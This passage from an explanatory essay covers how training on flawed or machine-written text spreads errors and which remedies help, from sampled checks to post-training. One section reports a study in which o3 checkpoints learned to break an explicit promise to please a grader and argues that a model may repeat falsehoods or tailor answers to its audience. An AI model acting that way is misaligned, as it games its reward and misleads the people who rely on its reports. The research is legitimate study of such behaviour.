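Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers discard their real data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Their conclusion seems right but incomplete. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds, citing a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir, that even accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

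Fresh real data in every round is a stronger safeguard than old data alone, but it doesn't fully prevent drift. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that even when image-type generators receive some fresh data each round, one of the approximations they rely on is enough to move them progressively away from the real distribution. The plain average behaves similarly. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's data is fresh and the rest is generated with a bias of $b$ relative to the previous round's estimate, the total bias settles at $b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This equals $b$ when half the data is fresh and $9b$ when a tenth is.

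### How much of the web is machine-written

The best current estimate of how much web text is machine-written comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that language models had written or edited the text on about 24 percent of all pages in August 2026, and on 33 percent of English-only pages. The share was 28 percent on the least connected sites and 12 percent on the most connected. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and ran detectors of machine-written text on them. To correct for false alarms, they counted how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written. To correct for misses, they used text of known origin.

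Those figures cover old and new pages together. For new text alone, the estimates range from about a third to a half:

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, applied a detector to English pages from the Internet Archive and put the share at roughly 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025.
- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, also found 35 percent, among English pages from July 2026 with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes that these are not a random subset.
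- The marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles and lists, and found that about half of new ones were mainly machine-written, a share that has been flat since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

The corrections matter a lot. Bestvater and colleagues used the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues but flagged only 10 percent of all English pages, old and new. They did not correct for misses. They also seem to have set a stricter threshold, since they flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages in their early snapshots. Visokay and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which is narrow for an estimate that depends so much on how often the detectors miss machine-written text. In tests, their detector caught only 36 percent of machine-written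 text in languages other than English.

Developers filter the pages they collect, so the share of machine-written pages in training data differs from the share on the web. The share in search results differs too. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports Graphite's finding that most machine-written articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers.

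### New evidence or repeated errors

A machine-written page adds evidence if its writer gave the model something new, such as notes from a council meeting. If the model only rewrote an existing article, the page repeats that article's errors but still counts as another passage. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that rewriting could make a set of news articles more varied in meaning, but that the rewrites left out some information from the originals. Rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped named people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human adaptations did.

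Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than other pages. They found no significant link between the share of machine-written text and the rate of false statements, but with only 33 monthly samples, this is weak evidence that accuracy held steady. Even if the error rate did not change, pages could have started repeating the same errors instead of making different ones.

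Different models' errors tend to coincide, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* and Kohli's test of nine models showed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By the formula for effective votes, the three models count as 1.2 independent ones. The comparison probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research.

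*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids part of this problem by counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so that models don't look alike merely because both are accurate. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, as the paper acknowledges, so good models could arrive at the same one independently. But a later learner that counts passages will be misled by a common wrong answer regardless of why it is common.

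Machine-written pages can make a myth more or less common, depending on whether the models repeat or correct it. Suppose 70 percent of human-written passages repeat a myth and a quarter of all passages are machine-written. If the models always repeat the myth, it appears as fact in 77.5 percent of all passages, and if they always correct it, that figure falls to 52.5 percent. Recent models do fairly well on famous misconceptions, so their text may help to correct those. Errors that most models share would become more common.

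Outdated facts are a likely example. Suppose that today a model whose knowledge ends before the town's election writes a page about the town without searching. The page will have today's date and the former mayor's name, so a later model that uses dates to decide which name is current will count the page as evidence for the former mayor.

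## What can bring a learner back to the truth

Any remedy for bias or drift has to add new information, because reprocessing the old data can't recover a target that those data don't identify. For example, if many web pages still name the previous mayor, a phone call to the town hall would settle who the mayor is now. The new information might be accurate values for a few cases, control over which cases get recorded, a source with different errors, a test that wrong answers fail, or somebody's judgement. Each of these depends on its own assumptions.

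### Checking a small sample

Checking every case is usually too expensive, but a learner can correct an average by checking a few chosen at random. For example, a program might estimate wheat yields from satellite pictures of 100,000 fields and get an average of 7.4 tonnes per hectare. Surveyors could then pick 100 of the fields at random and weigh the harvest. If the program's figures for those fields are 0.5 tonnes per hectare too high on average, the corrected estimate for all the fields is 6.9.

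The correction is uncertain because the gap differs from field to field. If the gap's standard deviation across fields is 0.3, its average over 100 fields has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Let $f$ be the prediction for a case and $Y$ its true value. With $N$ unchecked cases and $n$ checked ones, the estimate of an average is

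$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{\text{unchecked}} f \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{checked}} (f - Y),$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the spread of the gap and $\sigma_f$ the spread of the predictions. For the wheat fields, suppose that the true yields and the predictions both have a standard deviation of about 1.

| Data used | 95% interval | Systematic bias |
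|---|---|---|
| 100,000 satellite estimates | ± 0.006 | +0.5 |
| 100 weighed fields | ± 0.20 | none |
| Both | ± 0.06 | none |

Without the satellite, the surveyors would have to weigh about 1,100 fields to match the combined estimate. Ten times as many satellite estimates would hardly improve the combined estimate, because nearly all its remaining error comes from the 100 checks. Ten times as many checks would cut its standard error from 0.03 to 0.01.

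The method also works for quantities other than averages. To estimate the median yield, the learner takes a candidate such as 7 tonnes, counts the share of satellite estimates below it, and corrects that share by the difference found in the weighed fields. The candidates whose corrected share could plausibly be one half form an interval for the median. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. They acknowledge that the formula for averages is an old one, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

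Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much the predictions change the variance compared with using the checked cases alone. When only a small fraction of cases are checked, the predictions help if their covariance with the true values is more than half their own variance. If the satellite figures were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the gap would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the standard error would be 0.14 instead of the 0.10 from the weighed fields alone. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving the predictions less weight when they track the truth poorly.

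Song and colleagues list three assumptions:

1. The checked and unchecked cases come from the same population. If farmers with poor harvests refuse to let anyone weigh them, the measured gap may not apply to the other fields.
2. Nobody used the checked cases to build the prediction program. A program that had memorised the 100 harvests would have no gap on those fields and a large one everywhere else.
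3. The information the program needs, here a usable picture, is available for every case.

Song and colleagues showed, using housing prices, that reusing the training data produced intervals that were too narrow. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every method gave biased results, including the one that ignored the predictions. If that chance depends only on something recorded for every case, such as the region, weighting can correct the bias.

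Recent extensions relax some of these requirements or add guarantees. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to protect private data and keep the results valid while conditions change. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses predicted distributions instead of single predicted values, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

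Under drift, checks go out of date like any other data, so the learner has to keep making new ones. New CDC reports provided these checks in the combined flu model.

A trusted sample corrects an average but not the individual cases. Knowing that the program's estimates are half a tonne too high on average doesn't show which fields it got wrong. Similarly, fact-checking 100 of a language model's statements would give a fair estimate of what share of its statements are false, but it wouldn't correct the ones nobody checked.

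### Random selection and experiments

The surveyors' correction works because they chose the fields at random. Meng compares random selection to stirring soup, because a spoonful is enough to judge a well-stirred pot of any size. In Meng's identity, random selection keeps the correlation between a value and whether it is recorded close to zero, which collecting more data cannot do.

Meng concludes that small, good sources deserve far more weight than their size suggests. For example, suppose a database of a million people puts support for a policy about 2 points off, and a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points. The best weighted average gives the random sample 62 percent of the weight, although it contains only a thousandth of the people. (This calculation requires at least a rough idea of how biased the database is.)

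Inviting people at random isn't enough to prevent selection bias if many don't reply, because those who do have selected themselves. Random selection also doesn't correct measurement bias, such as false answers to an embarrassing question.

An experiment applies the same principle to causes. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Without it, 40 percent of severe cases and 80 percent of mild cases recover, and the two kinds are equally common. Doctors give the drug to 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones. In the hospital's records, 58 percent of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't take it. The drug appears to lower the chance of recovery by 14 points, and more records from the same doctors would only make that figure more precise.

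If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, both groups contain about the same mix of severe and mild cases. The recovery rates are then about 70 and 60 percent, and with 1,000 patients in each group the difference has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The coin toss also balances causes that nobody recorded, which adjusting for severity can't do.

The comparison assumes that patients take what they were assigned and that the researchers find out what happened to nearly all of them. It applies to other patients only if they respond to the drug in a similar way. Above all, someone has to be able to intervene. A learner that only reads existing text can't assign treatments at random, though it can learn from reports by people who did.

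### Sources with different causes of error

When nobody can check a case directly or run an experiment, a second source can still help if its errors have different causes from the first source's. The X-ray method helped reveal Millikan's error in this way.

To see how much different causes matter, split each instrument's bias into a part that all instruments of its type share, with a standard deviation of $\tau_c$, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of $\tau_u$. The average of $k$ such instruments, each with unlimited readings, has an error variance of

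$$\tau_c^2 + \frac{\tau_u^2}{k}.$$

Suppose several thermometers share an error of typical size $\tau_c$ = 0.1 degrees, and each also has its own independent error of typical size $\tau_u$ = 0.2 degrees. The typical error of their average is 0.22 degrees with one thermometer, 0.14 with four and 0.10 with a hundred. Adding more thermometers can't bring it below 0.1 degrees, because averaging reduces only the independent errors.

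The differences between the thermometers reflect only $\tau_u$, so a learner who judged the accuracy of a hundred thermometers from their scatter would report an uncertainty of 0.02 degrees, about a fifth of the actual uncertainty.

Another hundred thermometers of the same type would barely improve the estimate. But one instrument of a different type, with a typical error of 0.1 degrees from unrelated causes, would reduce the error of the combined estimate from 0.10 to 0.07 degrees. Similarly, after nine language models have given the same answer, a tenth adds little evidence, but a land registry or a laboratory test could add a great deal.

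It is hard to know whether the causes are different. A news article and an encyclopedia entry may both rely on one press release. Experimenters can also introduce a common cause by accident, for instance by looking hard for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value and stopping when it agrees.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Popular opinion matters much less for these questions, because a correct answer passes the check even if everyone expected a different one. In October 2026, for example, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

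The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x or y or not z". Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

Nobody had proved this, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of published results assumed it. *ETH-tight algorithms for finding surfaces in simplicial complexes of bounded treewidth* (2022) described proving that an algorithm could not be improved if the hypothesis was true as "a pragmatic and popular response". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed several such assumptions, including a stronger version of this one, in Computational Complexity's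 *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He thought researchers couldn't be completely confident in them but were unlikely to disprove them soon.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had found a faster algorithm. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly,

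$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any constant $c$, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Anthropic released its own paper, and two researchers posted simpler proofs.

The model had almost certainly learned from many papers that assumed the hypothesis and so were not independent evidence for it. Training on them evidently didn't prevent the model from finding an algorithm that contradicted the hypothesis, and the Lean proof let everyone else accept the result without trusting the model. But this was an easier case than a popular myth, because the papers openly described the hypothesis as unproved. A model that learned what they contained would have learned that the hypothesis might be false.

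Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer, it is no faster than exhaustive search. Timing it on any number of real problems would therefore have given no sign that the hypothesis was false.

A machine check in Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement says what it is meant to say. Szeider examined the formal statement in OpenAI's proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Writing such statements can be laborious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a fact about running times that was very complicated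 to formalise, though it was so obvious that an earlier written proof hadn't mentioned it. This difficulty may be temporary, because OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result of this kind before the post appeared.

A learner that can check answers may still fail to find a correct one. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system, which had just solved 372 major open problems, had succeeded on fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

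After correcting a false premise, people still have to recheck the conclusions that relied on it, since these may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on the false hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithm doesn't contradict. For a version of 3-SAT on flat networks, for example, the old hypothesis ruled out running times of $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$, and the replacement rules out $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The replacement is a safer assumption, but it is also unproved.

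Developers can also use checks during training. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30 percent of the time. If developers generate many answers and train the model only on those that pass the check, every new training example is correct, even though most of the model's answers were wrong. This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer. If it does so 1 percent of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of including at least one right answer.

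### Questions without a reliable check

Many questions have no test like this. For example, no program can verify whether a historical explanation is right or a research idea is worth pursuing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

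Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that this matters less, because AI can be worse at a task without improving at it slowly, and it is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. On this view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

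Both positions could be right, since a gap can persist while performance on both sides of it improves. The standard for measuring that improvement matters more for a learner's accuracy. If the standard is expert opinion, a model can come to match the experts ever more closely, including where they are all mistaken. Skills that carry over from mathematics might help a model notice such mistakes, but its corrections would then count as errors.

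### Training on human judgement

Developers already rely on human judgement in post-training. Raters typically compare pairs of answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods of this type that have reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the finding that chat models score higher on TruthfulQA than base models with similar general abilities.

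Common methods of training on human ratings reward the model for answers that raters like and penalise it for moving far from the base model. In a simplified calculation with a certain strength of penalty, the best compromise is a model whose odds of giving one answer rather than another are the base model's odds multiplied by the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If the base model gives the truth 30 percent of the time and a myth 70 percent, the trained model will give the truth more often than the myth only if raters prefer the truth more than 70 percent of the time.

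| Raters | Choose the truth over the myth | Model gives the truth after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly know the facts | 90% | 79% |
| The same, but choose at random a quarter of the time | 80% | 63% |
| Mostly believe the myth | 20% | 10% |

When raters are careless, post-training still moves the model toward the truth, but more weakly. When they share a misconception, it makes the model worse than it was before, and collecting more ratings from similar people only measures their preference more exactly. So post-training works best on misconceptions that the raters don't hold or can look up, and is least reliable on those that are as common among the raters as in the training text.

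The scoring system can introduce a bias even if every mark is accurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of a birthday therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored minus one, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 50 percent sure. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for false statements won't be enough while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

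### When a model learns to please its grader

A model might also learn something other than what the grader was meant to teach. If the grader always rewards true answers, "tell the truth" and "give the answer the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour, so training can't distinguish between them. This is the same identifiability problem, but it concerns the model's aims rather than its beliefs.

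*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the influence of a grader's preferences on a model from that of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the grader's preferences had no influence, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion would behave no worse than the other.

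They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on. How often they sided with other parties changed comparatively little.

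The early version broke the promise less often with either set of documents than with none, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. The models also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that people used.

None of these tests concerned common misconceptions, but the implication for them is troubling. A model that adopts its raters' false belief is mistaken, whereas one that aims to please the raters might repeat the falsehood even if it has the correct information, and change its answer for a different audience. Højmark and colleagues add that a wider range of training examples may not fix this, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full marks on all of them.

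### Students stronger than their supervisors

A learner trained on flawed judgements doesn't always copy the flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. They measured how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. If the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

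The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 after learning from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, as long as the training also encouraged it to stay confident when it disagreed with the labels. But when the task was to predict which chat answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to post-training, ordinary training on weak labels rarely recovered more than a fifth of the gap.

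Scattered wrong labels may do little harm to a strong model because it already represents the task well. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, as in the experiments with mathematics problems. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than a weak supervisor's errors were for the models they tested. They also noted that GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human text about such tasks, which may have made those tasks unusually easy to recover.

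### Changing the training text

Developers can also try to filter false passages out of the text before training. If 70 percent of the passages on some question repeat a myth, a filter that removes 80 percent of the false passages and 10 percent of the true ones brings the myth's share down to 34 percent. A model that picks the likeliest answer would then give the true answer. But a filter that favors popular claims over accurate ones, and removes 80 percent of the true passages and 10 percent of the false ones, would raise the myth's share to 91 percent.

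The filter therefore needs information beyond how popular a claim is, and it depends on the same assumptions as the remedy that supplied that information. A filter based on trusted sources is only as reliable as those sources, and one trained on people's ratings will learn the misconceptions the raters share.

Deleting a false passage also removes useful information. A model never trained on the myth about broken mirrors can't explain why it is wrong, and deleting an outdated page destroys an accurate record of its time. An editor could preserve more by rewriting, such as adding a date to the page about the former mayor or labelling the mirror myth a superstition. But rewriting can also teach a model falsehoods, as the experiments with invented documents showed.

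Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. That is easy in arithmetic, and a mayor's name can be checked against an official record. Expert consensus is the obvious standard for many other questions. It is usually the best guide available, but it can preserve an error that the experts share. For example, a filter that enforced the accepted value of the electron's charge in 1925 would have kept Millikan's figure and removed a more accurate one.

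Marking disputed claims as disputed would be safer than deleting them, though someone would still have to decide which disputes are serious. Developers could also keep a copy of what they remove and have people with access to other evidence check a random sample of the filter's decisions. A hundred such checks would estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but they would miss any error that the checkers share with the filter.
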